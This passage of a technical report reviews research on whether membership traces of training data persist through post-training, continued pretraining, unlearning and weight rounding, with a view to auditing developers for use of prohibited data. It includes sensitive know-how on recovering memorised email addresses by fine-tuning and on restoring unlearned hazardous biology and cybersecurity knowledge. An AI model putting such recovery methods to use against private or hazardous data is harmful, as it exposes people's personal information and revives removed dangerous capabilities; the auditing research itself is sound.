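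*Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a test in which the developers inserted book passages between 1 and 128 times into a training run of more than 9 trillion tokens. Neither model reproduced these passages more closely than passages it had never seen. The test doesn't cleanly measure dilution, because the developers had left some tokens out of the loss calculation to keep the models from reciting training text. Recitation is also a weak test of whether a text was in the training data.

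Scaling *Hubble*'s results to a larger run by multiplication assumes that the trace depends only on the copies' share of the corpus, that the model still has 8 billion parameters, and that the copies are spread over the whole run. On those assumptions, if 64 copies are easy to detect in 500 billion tokens, about 1,900 would be needed in 15 trillion. That figure could be far too high for a larger model or for data used near the end of training. It is equally uncertain whether the proportional growth in the OLMo 2 re-run continues beyond 32 copies, or holds when copies are trillions of tokens apart. All of these experiments used ordinary text, mostly in English, so they can't show how many copies of a genetic sequence would be detectable.

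## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning remove the trace?

An auditor will usually have to test a released assistant rather than the pretrained model behind it. Post-training can hide a trace from anyone who reads only the model's answers, but it seems to weaken the trace much less than long further pretraining does.

One reason is that post-training is short and changes the weights little. In the settings Banaei and colleagues list for OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning covered at most about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of what the model had already seen. The learning rate was less than half the mid-training rate at the start of supervised fine-tuning, about a thirtieth of it at the start of preference training, and about 1/150 of it in reinforcement learning. Supervised and preference training used no weight decay, and reinforcement learning used so little that it shrank earlier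 updates by less than 0.01%.

The other reason is that post-training mainly trains a model to respond in certain ways, such as following instructions and declining some requests. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that this can stop a model from reproducing books it has still largely memorized. They measured the share of a book's words that a model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words. Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after post-training, so the researchers could compare the two on the same books.

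| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Share of a book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Before post-training | Up to 92% |
| After post-training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The test books were by other authors, so the model can't have learned their wording from the fine-tuning. In three other models, fine-tuning on computer-generated stories brought back very little, which suggests practice at writing stories doesn't explain the recovery either. Liu and colleagues think the recovery depends on fine-tuning with the kind of text that was in the pretraining data.

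Short matches account for much of these scores. In the tests on the other three models, about three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. The models also reproduced popular books best. Those books have many copies online, so the result may not apply to a document that appeared only once in the training data. But the result does mean that an assistant's failure to recite a text is even weaker evidence that the model wasn't trained on it than the same failure before post-training.

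### What remained after OLMo 2's post-training

Banaei and colleagues tested what happens to fainter traces by putting both models from their mid-training experiment (the one trained on the inserted documents and the near-identical one trained without them) through the Allen Institute's official post-training. They used the same data, order and random seeds for both, then scored the documents as plain text. The figures below are for documents that the model was trained on once.

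| Stage completed | Average trace (nats per token) | Standard deviation across pairs | AUC | Detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.0309 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.0239 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference training | 0.0199 | 0.0343 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.0350 | 0.700 | 5.1% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.0355 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

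The last row is for the step that corresponds to the released assistant. There, 89% of the average trace remained, along with 74% of the AUC's advantage over guessing (0.197 out of 0.267). The AUC's advantage fell by a larger share because the trace also varied more from one pair of documents to the next. Post-training made the trace harder to detect more by increasing this variation than by shrinking the trace.

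Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average the most, and preference training then restored most of the loss, for reasons that remain unclear. Reinforcement learning changed it very little. A test for the whole collection would still be practical, because the formula that gave 13 matched pairs after mid-training gives about 21 for the final model.

Judgments about individual documents are less reliable. The correlation between a pair's original trace and its trace after the supervised stage was 0.59, but by the end of post-training it was only 0.32, so many documents that had stood out no longer did. The effect also depended on the type of document. The AUC for StackExchange posts fell from 0.962 to 0.745, while for arXiv papers it rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737.

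Supervised fine-tuning took 13,466 updates and left 70% of the trace. In mid-training, a similar number of updates had left only about a fifth of a fresh trace. The fine-tuning updates were smaller, and each covered a quarter as many sequences. The trace had also been fading for some time, so the parts that were easiest to erase had probably gone.

These results depend on an unusually good reference model, because the twin went through exactly the same post-training. Post-training changes the probability a model assigns to almost any text, so an auditor whose reference model had different post-training, or none, would have to separate those changes from the trace. The tested model had also been trained on the inserted documents fairly recently.

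### Looking for the order of a whole training run

A second line of evidence, covering many more models, comes from the test by Kuditipudi and colleagues for whether one model derives from another, perhaps through fine-tuning. If a suspect model's likelihoods follow the order in which the original model saw its training data, its weights probably came from that model.

The tester takes a random sample of texts from the original model's training transcript, along with the position of each text in the run. The tester scores every text with the suspect model, subtracts the score from an independent reference model, and calculates

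ρ = rank correlation between [L_suspect(d) − L_reference(d)] and t(d)

where t(d) is the training step at which the original model saw text d. A rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this high by chance. Here it follows from the shuffling, whereas p-values usually rest on assumptions about the data. If the developer shuffled the training data at random and the suspect model has no connection to the run, the true order is no more likely than any other to match the suspect's likelihoods. With four texts there are 24 possible orders, so a perfect match has a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. This holds whatever the texts contain, so the test doesn't need comparable non-members.

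For large samples, the tester can use a standard formula instead of listing the orders:

t-statistic = ρ × √[(n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)]

where n is the number of texts. Suppose the correlation is 0.01. With 10,000 texts the t-statistic is about 1, which gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.16. With a million texts it is about 10, and the p-value is around 10⁻²³. The test needs this many texts because the real correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

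A good reference model makes the test much stronger. In one comparison using a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the result was not significant without a reference (p = 0.21). The p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁹ with a reference of the same family and size, but only to 0.008 with Meta's Llama 3 8B.

### Results on fine-tuned models

Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to 29 models derived from Pythia and 12 from OLMo. Other developers made many of these models, using a range of supervised, preference and reinforcement methods. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases, though their detailed results appear to include a seventh exception. For models unconnected to the training run, the p-values were all above 0.1, as expected.

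The versions of OLMo 2 7B show how little some kinds of post-training matter:

| Model | p-value |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B before post-training | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| After preference training | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Official assistant, after reinforcement learning | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Official assistant, after another developer's reinforcement learning | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Official assistant, after another developer's supervised fine-tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

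More than half of the correlation remained in the last row. With a million texts per test, the p-values correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.008 in the first row and roughly 0.005 in the last. The last p-value is much larger than the others, which exaggerates the drop.

Three of the models derived from Pythia had p-values above 10⁻⁵, all at the 1.4-billion-parameter scale, the smallest that Kuditipudi and colleagues emphasise. These three had become much worse at predicting general text, with a loss on pretraining data of 4.5 to 5.6, compared with about 3 for the originals. That difference makes a typical token roughly 4 to 13 times less probable. A specialised model with a loss that high might still do its job well, but it would be a poor general-purpose assistant.

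The test also showed that the public documentation for a widely used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model is almost certainly wrong about its training data. The developers say they trained it on a version of the corpus without duplicates. But the model's likelihoods showed no sign of that version's training order, and they matched the order of the original corpus with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

### What a surviving order proves

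A significant result shows that a trace of the whole run's order has survived, but it doesn't prove that a given document was in the training data. Every text in the sample comes from the training transcript, so the test never compares training texts with texts from outside the run, which have no position to correlate. With a correlation of 0.008, position accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation in the ranks, far too little to work out where a single text came in the order.

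The result is still useful when an auditor has other evidence about the original run. Suppose a reliable transcript shows that a developer pretrained a model on a prohibited database. A second company then releases an assistant that it says it built independently. The order test could link the assistant to the original run even if no test could detect the database's individual records. The auditor can't run the order test without a transcript or a trustworthy sample from one.

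### After long continued pretraining

Most fine-tuning is too short to show whether a trace would survive another full pretraining run, so Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested models that had continued pretraining for much longer.

| Model | Further training | Text used in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation OLMo 7B | 544 billion tokens | 64 million tokens | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million tokens | Below 10⁻⁴ |
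| Pythia 6.9B | 70,000 steps, about half the full run | About 2.6 million tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |

For the two OLMo models, the test used the order of the first epoch and the likelihoods of the final checkpoint. The order was still detectable in both, but the signal was far weaker after the longer run, even with four times as much text. The models also differed in other ways. Smaller Pythia models kept less of the order than the 6.9-billion-parameter model did.

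The OLMo models were in later epochs by then, so much of the further training repeated text they had already seen, in a new order. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, repeated text erased traces much less thoroughly than new text did, so the order might fade faster in a model that kept training on new data. There are also signs that very small models retain only some of the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters on short stories for ten epochs, reshuffling the stories each time. Its likelihoods reliably reflected the order of the most recent four or five epochs, but not of every earlier one.

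This persistence does not contradict the finding that models completely lose their accuracy advantage on leaked benchmark questions. The order test adds up tiny differences over a million or more texts, while a benchmark has a few thousand questions at most, and accuracy can miss small differences. A prohibited collection will rarely be large enough for an auditor to pool evidence on that scale. None of these experiments followed randomly inserted documents through trillions of tokens of new text, so it is still unknown how much of an ordinary document's trace would remain.

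### Fine-tuning can bring faded data back

Further training can sometimes make a faded trace easier to see. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *The Janus Interface*. They trained GPT-2 models on emails from the energy company Enron, then on Wikipedia text until the models had largely lost the ability to give people's email addresses. They then fine-tuned the models on a small sample of the original name-and-address pairs and asked for the addresses of other people in the data.

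After fine-tuning on 30 example pairs, the largest model recovered 35% of the other addresses. Many of these were easy to guess because Enron built its addresses from employees' names. The model recovered 3.7% of addresses outside the company, still roughly 20 to 30 times as many as without fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered 699 of 1,000 target addresses after fine-tuning on 10 pairs, but many of these were also easy to guess.

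Chen and colleagues also compared the internal activity of a small GPT-2 model before and after forgetting. For names and addresses that they hadn't used to revive the model's memory, activity had changed mainly in the last layer and little in most others. The information seems to have remained in the model after it stopped affecting the output. After the brief fine-tuning, activity in the last layer returned almost to its state before the forgetting.

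Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, ran a better-controlled test on newer models. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. They trained two versions of each model, one on clean data and one with five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (programming) mixed into the first 2 billion tokens.

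The contaminated models did better on the leaked questions at first, but after training on another 23 billion tokens their advantage was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave the clean and contaminated models the same post-training on practice questions that didn't include the leaked ones. The gap reopened to more than 2 percentage points in nearly all the comparisons they report, and reached 4 points in the smallest model. This happened with both supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same question.

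The gap after GRPO may partly reflect real skill, because the contaminated models also improved on similar questions that hadn't leaked. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked questions. Gaps this small could also partly reflect chance differences between training runs, which the study's error bars don't include. The models also continued pretraining at a low learning rate, which probably helped the traces survive.

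Both studies suggest that an auditor could strengthen a weak test by fine-tuning the suspect model on material related to the prohibited data, then testing it again on documents left out of the fine-tuning. The auditor would need to apply the same fine-tuning to a reference model that was not trained on the prohibited data. Otherwise the auditor couldn't tell recovered knowledge from a newly learned habit, such as guessing an email address from a name.

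### When the suspect data were used in post-training itself

A developer could also use prohibited data during post-training. The model would then have seen the data recently, but that alone doesn't make them easy to detect. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, the best test that didn't use labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on mid-training data and 0.67 on post-training data. They attribute the differences to the type of data in each stage, mainly to mathematics problems, which are easy to detect.

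The training method matters more. In *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found little research on memorisation in reinforcement learning, but described one study of code completion by Pappu and colleagues. In that study, examples that a model memorised in supervised fine-tuning usually stayed memorised after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the model memorised almost none of the data used in the reinforcement learning.

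Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, investigated why. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2 7B on half of a set of 128 competition mathematics problems. In one experiment, the model learned from written solutions through supervised fine-tuning. In another, it attempted the problems itself, and GRPO rewarded it mainly for correct final answers.

| Training | AUC of a loss test on the written solutions |
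|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised, one epoch | 0.661 |
| Supervised, two epochs | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, matched to two epochs | 0.494 |

After reinforcement learning, the loss test performed no better than guessing, but the model's accuracy had changed. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the problems used in training and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out problems, widening the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 points. The evidence for a gap is thin, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 15.9 points, but it suggests a signal that likelihood tests miss.

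Reinforcement learning raised the loss on the written solutions by 0.56 nats per token for members, and the change for non-members differed by less than 0.01. Supervised fine-tuning had opened a gap of 0.16 between the two groups. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the written solution, which their reinforcement learning never used. An auditor who suspects that a developer used restricted problems for reinforcement learning should therefore compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on similar held-out problems.

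Reinforcement learning can also make training from an earlier stage harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning lowered the AUC of every detection method tested on models that had seen benchmark questions in supervised fine-tuning, although the models had not forgotten the questions. In the OLMo 2 experiment, reinforcement learning lowered the AUC by only about 0.01. The matched reference probably helped by correcting for changes that affected all text.

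Auditors can use reinforcement learning too. Dai and colleagues examined a method that rewards a suspect model for reconstructing the text in question. They tried it on a model that had already seen some mathematics problems in supervised fine-tuning. The extra training made the model worse at predicting solutions overall, but less so for the problems it had already seen. With the stronger version of the method, the resulting difference between seen and unseen problems was 0.18 to 0.20 nats per token. The amount of information about the solutions in the model's internal activity changed little, but the share that reached the output did change. This fits the earlier evidence that a trace can persist inside a model after it becomes hard to see in the model's answers.

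## Can unlearning remove the trace without leaving its own?

Unlearning is meant to remove a trace that ordinary further training weakens only as a side effect. The idea comes from privacy law. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased.

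A developer could try the same methods on prohibited data. In published tests, these methods usually leave either part of the original trace or new signs of interference, but an auditor often needs the model's weights to find them.

### Retraining and its cheaper substitutes

Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch without the data. The new model can't contain a trace of documents it wasn't trained on, but a second training run takes a lot of compute. Training Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, took about 1.7 million GPU-hours. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe an exact method that needs less compute. It splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Hayes and colleagues expect this method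 to be very hard to use with large modern models.

Even exact unlearning can reveal the removed data if someone kept the old model. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* presents an attack that extracts this data when the tester can query both the original and retrained models. An auditor should therefore keep copies of earlier releases where possible.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. According to *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), it requires only that the adjusted weights be similar to those of a retrained model. There are three main families of methods:

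- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, raising the loss on the unwanted data. Nothing limits how high the loss can go, so this can ruin the model. Most versions therefore also train on data that the developer wants to keep.
- Preference-style methods, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. They push its probability below the level in the original model, and the push weakens as the probability falls, which limits the damage.
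- Representation methods, such as representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupt the model's activations, the numbers it passes from one layer to the next. RMU steers the activations for unwanted text in a random direction and holds those for other text close to their original values.

### What successful removal would look like

Hayes and colleagues define the usual goal of unlearning as a model that nobody can tell from one retrained without the data. Retrained models differ slightly from one another by chance, so the unlearned model has to fall within their normal range.

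Suppose, using invented numbers, that models retrained without a document give it log-likelihoods between −2.63 and −2.57 nats per token, and the original model gives it −2.45. An unlearned model that scores −2.60 falls within the retrained models' range. A score of −2.50 is still too high, and a score of −4.00 is too low, because a model that had never been trained on the document wouldn't give it such a low likelihood. An auditor should therefore look for unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

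Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a standard that also covers information the model doesn't reveal in its answers:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, and nobody could guess it from general knowledge. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If unlearning has worked, nobody should be able to tell from the final weights which year was in the training data.

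### Damage to neighbouring texts

*Hubble* tested three unlearning methods on a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The model had seen a set of invented biographies and passages from little-read books 256 times each. The test was to remove half of these texts and keep the other half, with texts the model had never seen as a third group. Ideally, the model would treat the removed texts like the standard model, which never trained on any of them, and its results on the other two groups wouldn't change.

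The methods were RMU; representation rerouting (RR), which pushes activations away from their original direction; and SatImp, which varies how strongly it raises the loss on each token. None reached the target at any of the range of settings tried, though SatImp came closest. All three moved the removed texts towards the standard model's level, but they also made the model worse on the texts it was supposed to keep and on the unseen ones.

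These runs used Wikipedia text as the material to protect. When the researchers used the kept texts instead, the general pattern was the same, but RMU and RR did worse.

The damage to a model's performance on neighbouring texts may give an auditor a clue. If a model is unusually weak on everything resembling a prohibited database but normal elsewhere, the auditor has reason to investigate. But the auditor would need a comparable model to judge what is normal, and the weakness might only mean that the developer trained on little data of that kind.

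Texts with 256 copies are also an extreme case. A document seen once leaves a trace of perhaps 0.02 nats per token, so unlearning has far less to remove. But if it overshot by 0.02 nats, it would leave an equally large difference in the opposite direction. *Hubble*'s benchmark doesn't show whether current methods are precise enough to avoid that.

### Testing one example at a time

Many unlearning papers report that membership tests fail after unlearning. Hayes and colleagues suspected that these tests were too weak, because each test applied the same rule to every example. They adapted LiRA, the test that compares a model with two groups of specially trained models. In their version, one group trained on the example and then unlearned it, and the other never trained on it.

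They trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. They then ran each unlearning method on every classifier 40 times, removing a different random set of 200 images each time. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method. They used half of these to build the test and the other half to evaluate it.

Before unlearning, both the adapted test and the best of the simpler tests identified members with over 78% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the simpler test's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete removal, but the adapted test's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the simpler test's. The two tests ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so an auditor could compare methods with the simpler test, which takes less compute.

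Unlearning also made some images easier to identify. With one method, this happened to nearly 70% of the images the researchers meant to keep. A developer that removed one prohibited collection might therefore make another easier to detect.

They ran a similar experiment on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 planted ones, which were random strings, invented personal information and false answers. After 15 passes, the model could recite all the planted examples. They then tried to remove each type. The adapted test's accuracy stayed above 80% for every type except the random strings.

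The results for the random strings show how easily unlearning can go too far. One method had successfully removed the strings after two passes. By the tenth pass, the test worked as well as it had before unlearning, because the model now gave the strings an abnormally low probability. The researchers also designed a version of unlearning that took account of the test, but the test was still over 75% accurate.

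These results come from strong, recent traces, and few auditors could run the test that produced them. The test requires many models that have been through the same training and unlearning, and an outside auditor may not know which method the developer used. Individual verdicts were also unreliable. For one image that was generally easy to identify, the test was wrong for 10 of 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of their training batches.

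### Bringing the data back with a little training

A simpler check is to train the unlearned model briefly on related text and see whether the missing knowledge returns. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues used text that didn't contain the answers, so the model couldn't learn them again from it.

In one experiment, researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, an open model. They then fine-tuned it on general public information about the same subjects. Another language model rated Zephyr's answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

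| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on data to keep | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The unlearning in these runs used LoRA, which trains small added layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Knowledge also came back when the unlearning had changed all the weights.

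Hu and colleagues tested how closely related the text has to be. They trained Llama 2 7B to recite lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair, and then fine-tuned it on text that didn't contain "Mark".

| Text used for fine-tuning | Success in recovering "Mark" |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
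| English female names | 20% |
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |

Unrelated text helped only slightly. Repetition also mattered. After the longest fine-tuning, the model always recovered the pair if it had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of cases if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. An auditor may therefore have little success with documents that the developer used only once.

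Deeb and Roger used a stricter design to separate recovery from new learning. They collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They used three methods, including RMU, to unlearn all five groups from Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They applied the same retraining to the original model and calculated

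recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning hadn't done much damage to other knowledge. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice questions. For example, if the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model scored about 62% and recovered about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

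Their results also suggest that knowledge learned in a separate fine-tuning stage is harder to recover after unlearning. Many benchmarks add their data this way, so they may overstate how thoroughly unlearning removes pretraining data.

More recent studies found similar recoveries. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Yi-6B's score on the targeted material fell from 78.90 to 0 after unlearning by gradient ascent and returned to 78.21 after retraining. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a few related samples fully restored knowledge that had been unlearned by disrupting the models' representations. Training on biology could even restore knowledge of cybersecurity.

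Some unlearned models resist attempts to recover what was removed, sometimes because they have lost their general abilities too. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a recovery test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while versions that regained little had often become worse at other tasks as well. An auditor who recovers nothing should check that the model still works normally on other subjects.

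*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) provides the best evidence for more durable unlearning. When the researchers retrained models on a mix of removed and retained data, less of the removed text returned with their new method, FRP, than with any other method they tested. FRP's lead was less consistent under weaker tests that used only one kind of data. The tests used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose details a model learns in fine-tuning, so FRP may work less well on pretraining data.

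Recovered knowledge also differs from a membership signal because it may not show which texts the model was trained on. If an unlearned model regains facts about a virus, the auditor knows that the model once held them, but it could have learned them from a lawful textbook. The test is most useful for details that appear only in the prohibited data, such as unpublished measurements or canaries.

### Rounding the weights

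An auditor with the weights can also try reducing their numerical precision. This is called quantisation, and developers often use it to make a model cheaper to run. With 4 bits per weight, each one can take only 16 values.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) applied 4-bit rounding to models after unlearning. With unlearning methods that try to preserve the model's usefulness, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding. Rounding also moved most of the models back towards the original on a measure of membership leakage. Unlearning by gradient ascent without any protection for other data seemed to survive rounding, but only because it had destroyed the model's general abilities.

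The likely reason is that careful unlearning changes each weight very little. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.512 to 0.497. Both numbers round to 0.5, so rounding undoes the change. If this happens to most weights, the rounded model is almost the same as a rounded copy of the original.

This check takes little compute, and because it involves no new training, it can't teach the model anything. But rounding also disturbs a model's probabilities in general, which could hide a faint trace from a single exposure. The auditor should round the reference model in the same way before comparing the two.

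### Telling an unlearned model from an untouched one

The checks so far test for a particular piece of knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could tell that a model had undergone unlearning at all. They trained simple classifiers to distinguish original models from versions unlearned with RMU or NPO, using either the models' written answers or the activations just before the final output. They report detection accuracy of over 90% on questions unrelated to the unlearned material.

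The results behind that figure differ widely between methods and models. A third-party summary, PaperNotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, gives these results for questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Unlearning method | What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | Written answers | 99–100% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | Written answers | 54% |
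| Yi-34B | RMU | Written answers | 96% |
| All four models tested | RMU | Activations | Generally over 90% |

NPO changes a model's behaviour broadly enough to show in its answers. RMU makes a more local change, which an auditor without access to activations could miss in a small model. The larger model, with 34 billion parameters, was easier to classify from its answers. That is encouraging for audits of commercial systems, although 34 billion parameters is still small for such a system.

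The experiments were easier than a real audit because the classifiers only had to separate an unlearned model from its untouched original. An auditor would probably have to separate unlearning from every other kind of post-training, including training a model to decline dangerous requests. The auditor would also need known examples to train the classifier on. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one model generally worked on others, but PaperNotes lists Llama 3.1 8B as an exception.

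False alarms would also be a problem if few models have undergone unlearning. If 5 in 100 had, only about a third of the models flagged by a classifier with 90% accuracy would have undergone it.

### Evidence of what the developer removed

Even a reliable sign of unlearning wouldn't show that a developer had broken a rule. The developer might have been answering deletion requests, which privacy law can require it to do, or removing copyrighted text after a complaint. It might also have been making the model safer. RMU is mainly used to remove hazardous knowledge, including knowledge of biology, that a model has picked up from lawful sources. A developer that did this responsibly could look just like one hiding its use of a restricted pathogen database.

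The auditor therefore needs to know what the developer removed. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this called FUMA, which uses 258 unlearned models. In the basic version, the researchers unlearned one question-and-answer pair from Llama 2 7B, and the tester had to pick the unlearned question from five on the same topic.

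| Evidence | Correct first choice |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
| The model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% |
| The model's loss | 14.8–20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the added LoRA layers, relative to the other layers | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how much a training step on the question would change the weights. An auditor without access to the weights would have done little better than guessing.

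Success with the weights depended mostly on knowing which layers the unlearning had changed. In these models the LoRA layers were separate and easy to find, but a released model may not show where the developer changed it. The unlearning was also unusually intense, with 600 passes over a single pair.

When the tester did know the layers, the method didn't need a short list of candidates. In tests on 30 models, it searched 2,878 questions about public figures and ranked the right one first 90% of the time. Removing more pairs on the same topic increased the confidence of the identification, which could help an auditor looking for a whole collection.

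Chen and colleagues also found that a model's output statistics can help identify removed data, with over 70% accuracy, according to PaperNotes. Identifying the data wouldn't show why the developer removed it. If the developer says it was responding to deletion requests, the auditor can ask which data the requests covered and test whether any other data shows signs of removal.

### Can final weights prove that data were unlearned?

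Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that no test of the final weights can prove whether a developer has unlearned an example, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. Their argument starts from a single training step:

new θ = θ − γ × (average gradient over the batch)

The step depends on the batch only through the average gradient, so another batch with the same average gradient produces the same new weights. In the earlier problem of estimating an average, a batch containing the numbers 2 and 4 moves the estimate by the same amount as one containing 1 and 5. A developer that trained on 2 and 4 could therefore present a record listing 1 and 5, and the weights would be consistent with it. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

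If a developer could do this at every step that used an example, the final weights would be consistent with training both with and without the example. An auditor couldn't prove from the weights that the developer had used the example, and even an honest developer couldn't use them to prove that it had removed the example. Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure a developer follows, so an auditor has to check the procedure.

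Hayes and colleagues doubt that any one stopping rule for an approximate method can give the same guarantee for all models and data, because different examples need different amounts of unlearning. They note that this practical concern agrees with the earlier argument that guarantees should come from the algorithm.

Later researchers questioned how feasible forging is. A substitute batch would have to match the gradient's value for every weight in the network at once, which is much harder than finding another pair of numbers with the same average. The forged steps in the original experiments matched only approximately. Baluta and colleagues (2023) gave conditions under which no other batch could have produced exactly the same weights, and found that these conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled. They also showed that small mismatches grow as training continues, so the final models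 are visibly different.

Suliman and colleagues then considered an auditor who recalculates the recorded steps. Even honest records don't match the recalculation exactly, because different processors round numbers differently. But the researchers found that forged steps produced larger errors than rounding did, so an auditor could set a threshold to tell forged records from honest ones.

These replies help only an auditor who has checkpoints and a claimed record of the batches. An auditor with only the final weights has no individual steps to recalculate, and the original argument still rules out certainty, though not statistical evidence. If a model predicts thousands of prohibited documents better than matched documents that nobody used, it much more likely came from an unforged run that included them than from a run without them that happened to reach the same weights.

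## Would a developer keep the benefit of data whose trace has faded?

A developer who breaks a data rule usually wants a more capable model. If forgetting removed the added capability along with the membership signal, using the data and letting its trace fade would achieve nothing. Specific facts seem to fade about as fast as the text they came from, but general skill in a domain may last longer. Developers also have a strong reason to use their most valuable data late in training, where traces survive best.

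### Facts fade about as fast as their wording

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They resumed the pretraining of first-generation OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They showed the model each passage once, ten times at intervals of 100 steps, or repeatedly with a new wording each time. Training then continued on ordinary data.

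To measure what the model had learned, they tracked the log probability of a short phrase in three kinds of sentence. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several facts from the passage. Each exposure raised the probability of the phrase, which then began to fall. The share of the gain that the model kept was

share kept = [ℓ(t steps after the peak) − ℓ(before exposure)] / [ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(before exposure)]

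where ℓ is the log probability of the phrase. This share fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps:

drop between step t₁ and step t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

A model that follows this rule forgets as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The constant *a* measures how fast it forgets. The table gives the value of *a* for a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained on 500 billion tokens.

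| Sentence used in the test | Same passage ten times | New wording each time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase of that sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sentence that combines several facts | 0.20 | 0.15 |

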